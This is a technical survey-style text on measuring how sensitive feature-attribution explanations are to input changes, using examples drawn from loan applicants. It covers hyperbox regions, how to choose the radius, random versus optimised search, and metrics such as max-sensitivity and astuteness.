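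Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of these, 34% used one-at-a-time methods, 41% used methods that cover the whole input space, and the rest were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% used a model that was clearly linear. These figures concern the outputs of scientific models. When testing explanations, the explanation rather than the model has to be linear for segments to be enough. The gradient of a quadratic model meets this condition, but SHAP or LIME explanations of a decision tree rarely will.

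When a test moves only one attribute and the explainer is not random, any change in the explanation must come from that attribute. If a joint test moves all four attributes and B's explanation changes by 0.4, the tester cannot tell from that one result which of them was responsible.

Testers can keep this advantage and still cover more of the space by repeating the test from many starting points. Max Morris proposed this for model outputs in 1991. For each starting point, the tester changes attribute $i$ by a step $\Delta$ and calculates

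$$e_i = \frac{\text{output after the change} - \text{output before}}{\Delta}.$$

The mean of $e_i$ over the starting points measures the attribute's typical effect, and its standard deviation measures how much the effect depends on the starting point. Both numbers are necessary. To test an explanation, the tester can use one attribution as the output. If that attribution is $x_1x_2$, the effect of $x_1$ equals $x_2$. From starting points where $x_2$ is −1, 0 and 1, the mean effect is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the mean alone would suggest that $x_1$ has no influence. With 20 attributes and 30 starting points, the method needs 630 runs of the explainer.

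Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, study where to put the starting points. Random placement can leave large gaps, and an earlier method that spreads the points as far apart as possible pushes them towards the edges of the space. Yu and Joseph's designs cover the interior better while still changing one attribute at a time. They also offer a version in which some of the points are free of this restriction. It covers the space more flexibly but identifies the important attributes less accurately.

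A tester interested in one applicant can scatter the starting points within a small region around her. In the example with the gradient that jumps, suppose the tester draws ten starting points at random from the square and, from each, moves each attribute separately to both ends of its range. This takes 50 runs, including the starting points, and misses the jump only 0.3% of the time. Fifty points drawn at random from the same square would miss it 20% of the time, because the gradient differs in only 3% of the square. The segments miss it less often because they always reach the square's edges.

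## Testing several attributes together: hyperboxes

A loan application can contain several small errors of different sizes. The bank may know the applicant's age exactly, her income to the nearest 100 euros and her debts only from her own estimate. A segment varies one attribute at a time, and a ball gives all three the same limit once they are on a common scale. A hyperbox gives each attribute its own limits and lets them all change at the same time.

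### Definition and special cases

A hyperbox combines one set of allowed values for each attribute:

$$B = B_1 \times B_2 \times \dots \times B_d.$$

$B_j$ is an interval $[l_j, u_j]$ for a numeric attribute and a list of allowed categories for a categorical one. If the box is centred on the input, the interval is $[x_j - h_j,\; x_j + h_j]$, where $h_j$ is the half-width.

Several of the earlier regions are special cases of the hyperbox. A box with equal half-widths is a max-norm ball. A box with zero width in all attributes but one is a segment. A box that covers the full range of all attributes but one is a one-attribute cylinder that stops at the limits of the data. No box is a 1-norm or 2-norm ball in several attributes, because in a box the limit on one attribute never depends on how far the others have moved.

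In a centred box, the largest change in the explanation is $3h_1$ for explainer A and $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ for explainer B. Unequal half-widths can therefore decide which explainer looks more sensitive:

| Box | Half-widths | A's max-sensitivity | B's max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ known most accurately | 0.02, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| $x_1$ known least accurately | 0.1, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

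The two boxes differ only in which attributes the tester considers accurate.

Dividing the change in each attribute $j$ by its half-width $h_j$ turns a centred box into a max-norm ball of radius 1. The first-order formulas for that ball then apply if the tester multiplies column $j$ of the matrix $J$ by $h_j$. To first order, attribution $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j |J_{ij}| h_j$.

The box can extend further from the input in one direction than in the other. If each of B's attributes can rise by 0.1 but fall by only 0.02, B's first attribution can rise by 0.4 but fall by only 0.08. Categorical attributes have no derivative, so the tester has to repeat the calculation for every allowed combination of categories.

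### Setting the widths

The widths should depend on the reason for the test. If the test is meant to cover measurement error, rounding errors have exact limits, but random errors usually have no firm limit, so the tester has to choose a multiple of their typical size. A half-width of two standard deviations covers about 95% of normally distributed errors in one attribute. With 20 independent attributes, however, all the errors fall within such a box only 39% of the time. Raising this to 95% requires half-widths of about three standard deviations.

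If the test concerns changes in the applicant's life, the box will often be off-centre. Over the next six months, she can only get older, and she may expect to pay off 2,000 euros of debt but borrow no more than 500. Policy can also set the limits. If a bank promises to give the same main reason to all rejected applicants who earn between 30,000 and 35,000 euros, that range is the interval for income, even for someone who earns 34,900.

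The spread of the data is a less suitable basis for the box. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, take the training cases with a given prediction and let each attribute range a fixed number of standard deviations either side of its mean. The resulting box describes a group of cases, so an unusual applicant may fall outside the box for her own group.

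The tester can freeze an attribute by allowing only its original value. This makes sense if the bank knows the value for certain or the applicant cannot change it. Each frozen numeric attribute also halves the number of corners to check. But freezing can hide sensitivity, so the tester should report which attributes are frozen. For example, with half-widths of 0.1, freezing $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ lowers B's score from 0.4 to 0.1.

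### A test region or an explanation

So far, the box has been a test region that the tester chooses before running the explainer. In other work, the box is itself the explanation, and its size depends on how far the inputs can change before the prediction changes.

Using a computed box of this kind as the test region is a mistake, because more sensitive models get smaller boxes. For example, if the explanation is the gradient and the output may move by up to 0.05 from its value at $x = 1$, the computed box runs from 0.975 to 1.025 for $f(x) = x^2$ and from 0.9975 to 1.0025 for $f(x) = 10x^2$. Max-sensitivity is about 0.05 in both boxes, even though the second model's gradient changes ten times as fast. A box with a fixed half-width of 0.01 shows this difference, giving max-sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.2.

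### Computing a box around one applicant

Dandl and colleagues start with a closeness interval, which contains the predictions that count as unchanged:

$$Y' = [f(x) - \varepsilon_L,\; f(x) + \varepsilon_H].$$

For an applicant with moderate credit risk, the closeness interval could be default probabilities from 30% to 60%. They then look for the greatest-coverage box that contains the applicant and has a precision of 1. Coverage is the share of all inputs that lie in the box. Precision is the share of inputs in the box whose predictions lie in the closeness interval. In practice, both are estimates from a finite set of data points.

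A box is maximal if extending any of its intervals, or adding any category, would bring in a prediction outside the closeness interval. There can be many maximal boxes. Suppose two attributes each run from 0 to 2, the prediction stays the same as long as $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, and the applicant is at $(0, 0)$. Each attribute alone can rise to 1, but a box that extends to 0.9 on the first can extend only to 0.1 on the second. That box is maximal and has an area of 0.09, while the largest box extends to 0.5 on both and has an area of 0.25.

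Dandl and colleagues prove that in a maximal box, any attribute the model ignores has its full range. They also prove that in a box with a precision of 1, any attribute that could change the prediction on its own has less than its full range. But an attribute can also have less than its full range even if it could never change the prediction on its own.

To limit the search, they first vary each attribute separately until the prediction leaves the closeness interval. They call the box formed by these ranges the largest local box, and prove that it contains every box around the applicant that has a precision of 1. Predictions at its corners may still fall outside the closeness interval, because the ranges come from changing one attribute at a time.

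In the paper's example, a 22-year-old woman wants to borrow 4,000 euros over 30 months to buy a car. The model classifies her as a moderate risk, so the bank rejects her application.

| Attribute | Applicant | Changed alone | Changed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19 to 75 | 19 to 22 |
| Loan in euros | 4,000 | 2,127 to 8,424 | 4,000 to 5,389 |
| Months to repay | 30 | 6 to 44 | 26 to 33 |
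| Job | skilled | any | skilled or highly skilled |
| Housing | rents | any | rents |
| Current account balance | moderate | little or moderate | little or moderate |

Her sex, her savings and the purpose of the loan can take any value in both columns. Her age can take any value in the data without altering her risk class if nothing else changes, but when the other attributes can change too, the joint box allows no age above 22. If each category counts equally, the joint box fills only about 0.05% of the largest local box.

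The limits in the joint column apply as a set. Its lower limit for the loan is 4,000 euros, but if nothing else changed, the loan could fall to 2,127 euros without changing her risk class. A box that held her age and housing fixed might also leave more room for the loan. The column supports statements such as "even if you had more savings and a highly skilled job, you would still be a moderate risk". It also shows that no change within the box would move her into the low-risk class, but it does not show which changes would.

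### Searching for the box

Finding the largest box is NP-hard unless the tester fixes in advance which attributes define it. Dandl and colleagues adapted three existing methods, two of which start from the largest local box and shrink it.

MaxBox picks a data point that is in the box but has a prediction outside the closeness interval. It then creates smaller boxes that exclude this point, each by moving one limit of one attribute. It discards boxes that leave out the applicant or cannot beat the coverage of the best box found so far, and continues until no boxes are left to split.

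PRIM peels thin slices off the box. Each slice contains about 5% of the points at one end of a numeric attribute, or all the points in one category. PRIM keeps removing the slice that leaves the highest precision until the precision is 1. It then tries to paste slices back on without lowering the precision. It breaks ties at random, so two runs can return different boxes.

MAIRE starts with a small box around the applicant and expands it, using gradient-based optimisation to increase a smooth approximation of coverage. It corrects the box when precision falls too low or the box no longer contains the applicant. It returns the largest box it found with a precision of 1.

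The comparison also included Anchors, an older method that either leaves an attribute free or fixes it to the applicant's value. With numeric attributes, this can produce very narrow rules, so Dandl and colleagues divided each attribute's range into 20 bins for Anchors.

Their 2023 benchmark used six datasets with 7 to 18 attributes, four models per dataset and five inputs per dataset. They also tested a post-processing step that samples new points, peels off parts of the box with wrong predictions and extends the box where it can. These are the results when the methods searched using training data:

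| Method | Maximal, judged on training data | Maximal, judged on new points | Maximal on new points after post-processing | Model calls before post-processing | Model calls after post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 60% | 6% | 41% | 184 | 55,769 |
| PRIM | 42% | 18% | 39% | 184 | 46,070 |
| MAIRE | 18% | 4% | 41% | 184 | 68,126 |
| Anchors | 27% | 16% | 40% | 26,402 | 94,448 |

When Dandl and colleagues checked MaxBox's boxes with new points, more than half could still be extended, even after post-processing. Before this check, most had seemed impossible to extend. An applicant may therefore be able to vary her attributes more than her box suggests.

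MaxBox had the highest precision on training data and new points, followed by MAIRE, but on new points MaxBox's lead over MAIRE and PRIM was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. PRIM had the highest average coverage, but its boxes included new points with predictions outside the closeness interval. Post-processing improved coverage and precision but made results less consistent across repeated runs. Generating all the boxes took 63 hours spread over 20 processors, even though the datasets were small.

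The reliability of a precision of 1 also depends on how many points the method checked. If 100 random points in a box all have the right prediction, up to about 3% of the box could still have the wrong one, at 95% confidence. The training data may have far fewer points in the box. If each of nine independent intervals contains half the applicants, the box contains about two in every 1,000.

### Stable predictions with changing explanations

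Subhash and colleagues argue that for a box of this kind, model sensitivity and explanation sensitivity are equivalent, because the box only shows the model's decisions. They propose measuring both by precision. This is wrong whether the explanation is an attribution or the box itself.

For attributions, suppose the default probability is $f(x_1, x_2) = 0.45 + x_1x_2$ and both attributes can range from −0.3 to 0.3. The output stays between 0.36 and 0.54, so the applicant is always a moderate risk and the box has a precision of 1. But the gradient, $(x_2, x_1)$, changes a great deal:

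| Input | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0.47 | (0.2, 0.1) |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.47 | (0.1, 0.2) |
| (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.47 | (−0.2, −0.1) |

The second input swaps the order of the attributes, and the third reverses both signs. Max-sensitivity over the whole box, measured from the first input, is 0.64. Elsewhere in their review, Subhash and colleagues cite research on this effect, which found that the surface of inputs sharing one output value tends to be highly curved, so the gradient can turn sharply along it.

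The box can also change while the prediction stays the same. In the earlier example where $x_1 + x_2$ must not exceed 1, the largest box around an applicant at $(0.9, 0)$ lets $x_1$ range up to 0.9 and $x_2$ up to 0.1. This box contains the point $(0, 0)$, but the largest box around that point lets both attributes range up to 0.5. The two boxes overlap in only 17% of the area they cover together. To measure the sensitivity of a box explanation, a tester can use 1 minus this share as the distance. Dandl and colleagues used a similar overlap to compare repeated runs on the same input, and left the effect of slight changes to the input for future research.

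The precision formula in the review also omits the absolute value. It counts a prediction as close if $f(x') - f(x) < \lambda$, so a fall in default probability from 50% to 5% would count as close. The closeness interval avoids this problem because it has limits on both sides.

A box can show where an explanation holds if the search tests the explanation instead of the prediction. Dandl and colleagues suggest looking for the box in which LIME's linear model stays within a tolerance of the model it explains. For example, the tangent to $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ is $2x - 1$, and its error is at most 0.01 for $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1. This range is about four times as wide as the box in which the prediction stays within 0.05 of $f(1)$. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest max-norm ball in which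 one explanation meets a quality standard with high probability when applied to other inputs. Their method uses only the model's outputs, and they point out that users could reuse one explanation throughout the ball.

Testers can also reverse a sensitivity test by fixing the tolerated change in the explanation and reporting the box. With a tolerance of 0.3, A's box lets $x_1$ move by 0.1 and the other three attributes move without limit. B's box lets all four move by 0.075. A box may be easier for an applicant to understand than a sensitivity score, because its limits are in the units of her own form.

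### Widths as attributions

Ikeno and Hara (2018) turn the widths of a box into attributions in *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization*. They look for a box centred on the input that has the largest possible sum of half-widths without the model's class changing anywhere inside it. They treat attributes with small half-widths as important, because a small change in them could alter the class. To test this, they greyed out the pixels ranked least important in 200 animal photographs. The classifier's decision almost never changed, even with half the pixels grey, and the nine other methods they tested did worse.

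The sum is a risky objective, though. Suppose the class stays the same as long as $1.1x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, and the input is $(0, 0)$. The two attributes matter almost equally, but the largest sum comes from giving the first a half-width of 0 and the second a half-width of 1. If the coefficients swap places, so do the half-widths. A very small change in the model can therefore reverse the explanation. Maximising the area instead gives half-widths of 0.45 and 0.5, which better reflect the small difference between the coefficients.

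Ikeno and Hara say their method solves the problem without approximation, but it checks the box using 32 random points per step. Each of their images has 150,528 values. If a model were linear and every value had the same effect, a typical random point would move the output only 1/672 as far as the worst corner of the box. Random sampling could therefore show no change of class even when the box is far too large.

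### Boxes with a guarantee

Logic-based methods encode the model as constraints and use a solver, rather than sampling, to prove that no input in the box has a different class. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from an abductive explanation, a minimal set of attributes whose exact values guarantee the class whatever the other attributes are. It then widens those values into intervals or sets of categories. For numeric attributes, it widens the interval in small steps and checks the guarantee after each one.

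*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) replaces the small steps with a calculation of the nearest value that would change the class. Its first method, Onestep, widens each attribute's range as far as possible before moving to the next, so the result depends on the order of the attributes. In the example with $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, it lets $x_1$ rise to 1, after which $x_2$ cannot increase.

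Their second method, Twostep, first extends each attribute by only a fraction of the available room. With a fraction of one half, $x_1$ rises to 0.5. Then $x_2$ could also rise to 0.5, but it gets only half of that, 0.25. A second round extends $x_1$ to 0.75. The box has an area of 0.19, much better than Onestep's zero but below the best possible 0.25.

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the methods on 12 datasets. For neural networks, with a fraction of one quarter, the average box contained this many cases from the dataset, including the one it explained:

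| Dataset | Attributes | Cases in the dataset | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 748 | 150 | 158 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The headline improvement of 72.6% comes from the glass data, where it means about one extra case per box. With 13 or more attributes, the boxes rarely contained any case but the original. The guarantee is still valid, but an explanation that applies to only one case in the data shows little about how the model treats other cases. On networks with a single small hidden layer, Onestep took up to 1.9 seconds per explanation and Twostep up to 4.9.

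*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) argues for the box that applies most broadly, since people usually get only one explanation and the broadest is the most likely to seem sensible. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand the model, but an applicant may prefer a smaller box that leaves more room in the attributes she can change.

Some models provide boxes without a search. Every leaf of a decision tree is a box, and *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) uses the leaf's limits as the explanation. This box can be smaller than necessary, because a neighbouring leaf may make the same prediction. *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (2025) builds entire classifiers from boxes and lists the large number of boxes as one of the main difficulties.

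Boxes can also depend on attributions. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) uses an explainer to find the relevant attributes for each input, then builds boxes using only those attributes. If the explainer is unstable, a slight change to an input can move it to a different set of boxes. *GRANITE* (2026) reverses the dependence. It divides the input space into regions and computes attributions using only reference data from the same region, which is meant to reduce disagreement between explainers.

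Regional reference data can make explanations jump at a border. Suppose $f(x) = 3x$, the data is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a border at 1 divides it into two regions. The SHAP attribution is $3(x - m)$, where $m$ is the mean of the reference data. With all the data as reference, the attribution is −0.03 at $x = 0.99$ and 0.03 at $x = 1.01$. With regional data, the means are 0.5 and 1.5, so the attributions become 1.47 and −1.47. GRANITE might not divide such a simple model, but testers should check inputs on both sides of any border it creates.

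### Corners and correlations

The corners of a box, where every attribute takes an extreme value, often determine max-sensitivity. With half-widths of 0.1, B scores higher than A, but its explanation moves by more than A's maximum of 0.3 in only 0.5% of the box, near the two corners where all four attributes rise or all four fall. If the errors are independent, they will rarely combine this way, and B's higher score reflects an unlikely case, but if they have a common cause, such as a wrong exchange rate applied to every amount, those corners may be the most realistic part of the box.

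A box also ignores correlations. Suppose age and years in work have a correlation of 0.9, and each can move by one standard deviation. The corner where both rise is at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while the corner where one rises and the other falls is at 4.47. An ellipsoid based on the correlations excludes the second corner, and a plausibility filter can remove it. Sometimes it is enough to replace years in work with starting age, because a sensible minimum starting age rules out cases such as a 20-year-old with 30 years' experience.

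Implausible corners also affect computed boxes. Dandl and colleagues want to describe the model, so they sample new points evenly across the largest local box, even where no real person could match them. If the model makes an odd prediction for an impossible applicant, the box has to exclude that applicant, which can narrow the ranges for real ones. Dandl and colleagues leave correlations and causal relations for future work.

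Even if every input is plausible, the region where the prediction stays the same may not be box-shaped. The largest box inside a circle fills 64% of it, but the largest box inside an ellipse tilted like data with a correlation of 0.9 fills only 15%. Chen and colleagues compared boxes, spheres, flat boundaries, quadratic surfaces and neural networks as ways to describe a region. They scored each region by multiplying the probability that inputs inside it get the target prediction by the probability that inputs outside it do not. Quadratic surfaces, which include tilted ellipsoids, scored best or nearly best on both datasets in this comparison.

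On German credit data, Chen and colleagues' full method scored 0.75, while boxes built from the attributes chosen by six other methods scored between 0.46 and 0.55. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of boxes, because those six methods choose attributes and Chen and colleagues added the boxes afterwards. The second probability also matters little in a sensitivity test, since explanations outside the region do not have to differ.

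Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, derive regions of any shape from a solver's proof that the class cannot change. On a heart-attack model with 13 attributes, this took 0.04 seconds and one solver call, compared with 0.53 seconds and about 40 calls for a box. But the regions needed 51 inequalities on average, while the box needed about nine. Simplifying the regions as far as possible reduced one version to about four inequalities, but took 17 seconds. Neither kind of region consistently contained the other. The freer regions can express relations between attributes, such as a cholesterol limit that depends on age, but a patient can check a box's limits one attribute at a time.

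## Setting the radius and searching the region

A max-sensitivity score depends on both the size of the region and how the tester searches it for the largest change. In a box where every half-width is 0.1, toy explainer B is more sensitive than A, but a tester who takes ten random draws from that box will usually rank A as more sensitive.

### Sizes based on errors and on real neighbours

For a test about measurement error, the radius should cover the errors that actually occur. A bank could check a sample of applications against payslips and account statements, then calculate the standard deviation of the differences for each attribute.

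When distances are divided by these typical errors, the radius has to grow with the number of attributes, just as the half-widths of a box do. If eight attributes have independent, normally distributed errors, a 2-norm ball with a radius of two standard deviations contains the combined error only 14% of the time. Containing it 95% of the time requires a radius of 3.9 standard deviations.

To test whether similar applicants get similar explanations, it is better to base the radius on the distances between real applicants. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 applicants and eight independent, normally distributed attributes, each divided by its standard deviation. For someone who is average in every attribute, the nearest other applicant is typically 0.88 away. With four attributes, the distance is 0.28. Correlations bring neighbours closer, but a ball of radius 0.1 around an applicant can easily contain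 nobody else. A radius of 0.1 is fine for testing small corrections to a form, but too small for comparing people.

The typical distance to the nearest neighbour is a reasonable radius for that comparison. The tester should use the same radius for everyone, because a radius based on each applicant's own neighbours would give unusual applicants larger regions and therefore higher scores.

Khan and colleagues use a much larger radius, the median distance between all pairs of training cases, so half of all pairs count as neighbours. In the example with eight attributes, the median is 3.8 standard deviations, enough to change every attribute by 1.35 standard deviations at once. A test with this radius measures the explainer's behaviour across the whole dataset more than its behaviour near one applicant.

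### Sweeping the radius

When nothing in the application fixes the size, the tester can repeat the test at several radii and report a curve. The order of two explainers may depend on the radius. A and B keep their order within any one type of ball, because both are linear. But suppose explainer C's only changing attribution is 0 until $x_1$ has risen by more than 0.15, and 1 after that:

| Radius | A's max-sensitivity | C's max-sensitivity |
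|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |

A tester who used only a radius of 0.1 would call C perfectly stable, while one who used only 0.2 would prefer A.

A straight line through zero suggests that the explanation changes smoothly, and a sudden step in the curve suggests that it jumps. If the curve stays well above zero as the radius shrinks, either the explainer varies randomly or the input lies almost exactly where the explanation jumps.

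True max-sensitivity cannot fall as the radius grows, because the larger region contains the smaller one. If the measured curve falls, the search at the larger radius missed a change that the tester had already found at a smaller one. The tester should carry the earlier maximum forward.

### Too small and too large

At a very small radius, the test may measure only noise. Suppose an explainer's random variation has a standard deviation of 0.01. In 200 runs on an unchanged input, the largest deviation from the average will typically be about 0.03, which is also A's true max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.01. The tester can find this noise level by running the explainer on the unchanged input as many times as in the real test.

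Rounding can also hide small changes. In the common 32-bit number format, a computer stores incomes near 30,000 euros in steps of about 0.002 euros, so it may lose a smaller change.

Small numeric noise also fails to switch categories. Pereira and colleagues stored categories as 0-or-1 columns and set noise bounds of 0.01 and 0.05. On average, 37% of the attributes in their datasets were categorical. A decision tree that splits a 0-or-1 column at 0.5 treats 0.95 the same as 1, so this noise never changes which branch the tree takes at that split. A logistic regression would respond to the 0.95, but an applicant is either self-employed or not, so that value is unrealistic. The tester should switch categories separately from the numeric noise, replacing one whole value with another.

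If the radius is too large, the changed input describes a different person. With a max-norm radius of one standard deviation, for example, a 40-year-old earning 30,000 euros can become a 50-year-old earning 40,000. A good explainer may well produce different explanations for these two people. The radius may be too large if it exceeds the distance between most real neighbours, or if the prediction changes in many of the draws.

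### How far random draws fall short

The easiest way to estimate max-sensitivity is to draw random inputs from the region and keep the largest change in the explanation. This estimate can be far below the true maximum, but it can't exceed it unless the explainer's own output varies randomly.

Suppose an explanation moves by the sum of the changes in $d$ attributes, each of which can move by up to $h$. The worst case is $dh$, when all of them move fully in the same direction. A uniform draw between $-h$ and $h$ has a standard deviation of $h/\sqrt{3}$. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum has a standard deviation of $h\sqrt{d/3}$. The worst case, measured in standard deviations of a random draw, is therefore

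$$\frac{dh}{h\sqrt{d/3}} = \sqrt{3d}.$$

For 8 attributes this is 4.9, and for the 150,528 values of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is 672. The largest of ten draws is typically only about 1.8 standard deviations from zero. More draws help slowly:

| Random draws | Share of the maximum found, 8 attributes | Share found, 150,528 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 0.27% |
| 200 | 57% | 0.43% |
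| 10,000 | 74% | 0.59% |
| 1,000,000 | 85% | 0.74% |

An explanation that depends on a single attribute does not have this problem, so sampling favours explanations that depend on many. In the four-attribute box with half-widths of 0.1, the true maxima are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Ten draws typically find 0.28 for A and 0.21 for B. With 200 draws, the typical results are 0.30 and 0.31, and B comes out as more sensitive only about two times in three. Changing the number of draws can therefore reverse a ranking. Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, uses ten draws by default, and Quantus uses 200.

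After ten draws, the tester can still be 95% confident that at most 26% of the region would move the explanation further than the largest change found, whatever the number of attributes. After 200 draws, the figure is 1.5%. This is useful if the changed inputs in the test are as likely as they are in practice, but it doesn't limit how far the explanation could move in that 1.5%.

### Searching for the worst case

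An optimiser uses earlier results to choose the next input. When the explanation is nearly linear, changing one attribute at a time is enough to find the worst corner. For an explanation that sums eight attributes, it takes nine runs to find which way to move each attribute and a tenth to confirm the maximum. A million random draws typically reach only 85% of that maximum.

For differentiable explanations, an optimiser can follow the gradient of the explanation's change. It may stop at a local maximum, so the tester should start it from several points. LIME, SHAP and explanations of decision trees usually require derivative-free methods. With any method, the largest change found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A test meant to cover manipulation needs an optimiser rather than random draws alone, because some people deliberately alter inputs to change the explanation.

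Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation to estimate the local stability ratio. This method suits slow explainers because it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next input. They allowed 200 runs per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because these took longer. They searched a box with half-widths of 0.1 instead of the ball in their formula because this made the optimisation much easier, but still used the 2-norm in the ratio's denominator.

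Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained random forests with LIME and SHAP on several standard tabular datasets, and compared seven explainers on 100 MNIST digits. Overall, they found that explainers that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than gradient-based ones, and LIME was the least stable on the digits. The smaller search budget for LIME and SHAP cannot explain this result, because fewer runs give the optimiser fewer chances to find a high score. Random variation could explain part of it, since noise can inflate the ratio that the optimiser maximises when distances are very short. They do not describe a correction for this.

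They also added random noise to a digit, without searching for a bad case. The predicted probability barely changed across three noisy copies, but the explanations varied considerably. This result matters more for everyday use than the worst cases do, although it comes from one example.

### Checking observed neighbours

For COMPAS, whose attributes are categorical, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared only real cases. They took about 600 test cases and calculated the ratio for every pair within a distance of 0.1. This is easy to compute because the tester explains each case only once and doesn't have to generate new inputs.

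However, the data may contain too few neighbours. If the categories are stored as 0-or-1 columns, a radius of 0.1 includes only people who match in every category. Two people with identical records have a distance of zero, which makes the ratio undefined. The tester should therefore report how many neighbours each case had, and leave out cases with none instead of giving them a score of zero.

Khan and colleagues turn comparisons of real cases into a probability, which they call explainer astuteness. For two cases $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the data, it is

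$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\Big(\|E(f,x) - E(f,x')\|_p \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|_p \;\Big|\; \|x - x'\|_p \le r\Big).$$

If astuteness is 0.95 at $\lambda = 3$, 95% of neighbouring pairs have a stability ratio of at most 3. A few extreme pairs barely affect astuteness, but a single one can determine the maximum ratio. Since no value of $\lambda$ is obviously right, Khan and colleagues plot astuteness against $\lambda$ and report the area under the curve.

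They prove guarantees about this measure for smooth models. If the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in input, exact SHAP explanations have an astuteness of 1 at $\lambda = 2d^{1/p}L$. With eight attributes and the 2-norm, that is $5.7L$. For RISE, the guarantee holds at half that value. In experiments with neural networks, restricting $L$ during training made the explanations more astute, but the guarantees were often loose. The measured area under the curve exceeded the guaranteed area by 0.003 to 0.761.

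Like the original stability ratio, astuteness depends on the size of the attributions and gives a constant explanation a perfect score. Khan and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1.1. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, LIME scored higher for a neural network (0.506 against 0.130), but SHAP scored higher for logistic regression (0.177 against 0.045). They say astuteness generally agrees with relative input stability, the percentage-based ratio, but the same explainer did better on both measures in only five of their eight comparisons.

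They also point out a problem with LIME for tabular data, which can sort numeric values into bins. Two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, while two almost identical applicants on opposite sides of a bin's edge may get completely different ones.

### When the average is the better target

For random errors, average-sensitivity is more relevant than the maximum only if the draws follow the distribution of those errors. It is much easier to estimate. For the explanation that sums its attributes, the estimated average has a standard error of about 5% with 200 draws and about 24% with ten, whether there are 8 attributes or 150,528.

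A high percentile, such as the change that 95% of draws do not exceed, is a useful compromise between the average and the maximum. Unlike a sampled maximum, it does not keep growing as the tester adds draws. The maximum is still the right target when a bank promises that no correction within a stated range, however unlikely, will change the main reason.

### The original max-sensitivity experiments

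Yeh and colleagues use the 2-norm by default, but they measured input changes in their experiments with the max-norm. They drew 50 random images from a max-norm ball of radius 0.1, scaled every explanation to length 1 and averaged the scores over 50 original images.

Smoothing lowers the gradient's score on MNIST from 0.86 to 0.23. For explanations of length 1, these scores are equivalent to cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.97. Yeh and colleagues smoothed each explanation by averaging it over 200 random images from a max-norm ball of radius 0.2.

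A toy example in the paper shows why this can also make explanations more faithful. The model's gradient alternates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in narrow bands. At the input $(20, 11.9)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, as if the second attribute had no influence, yet raising that attribute to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The average gradient over a very large ball is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which describes the model better.

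They also tested attributions multiplied by the image's difference from a blank baseline. The comparison included Square, an explainer built to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed:

| Dataset | Measure | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Max-sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| MNIST | Infidelity | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Max-sensitivity | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
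| CIFAR-10 | Infidelity | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet | Max-sensitivity | 1.16 | 0.59 | 1.33 |
| ImageNet | Infidelity | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that smoothing improved both measures for every explainer and dataset, but the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was the same to two decimal places with and without smoothing. On ImageNet, Square was the most faithful of the explainers compared and the least stable.

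As the smoothing radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. A tester who chose the radius by sensitivity alone would therefore smooth too much.

One reason given for recommending max-sensitivity is that random sampling can estimate it robustly. The sampled score may well be similar from run to run, but it can still be far below the maximum. For an explanation that sums all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the largest score from 50 draws is typically only 5% of the maximum.

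The paper also gives two scores for the same gradient explanation on MNIST, 0.56 in the main results and 2.32 in a later comparison with an adversarially trained network. Two explanations of length 1 cannot be more than 2 apart, so the higher score must come from a different calculation.

### One name, several calculations

By default, Captum draws ten inputs from a max-norm ball of radius 0.02 and divides the largest change in the explanation by the length of the original explanation. If all the attributions double, Captum's score is 1. Yeh and colleagues rescale both explanations in their experiments, so their score would be 0. If the original explanation has length zero, Captum divides by 1. A change of 0.1 therefore scores 100 when the original length is 0.001, but 0.1 when it is zero.

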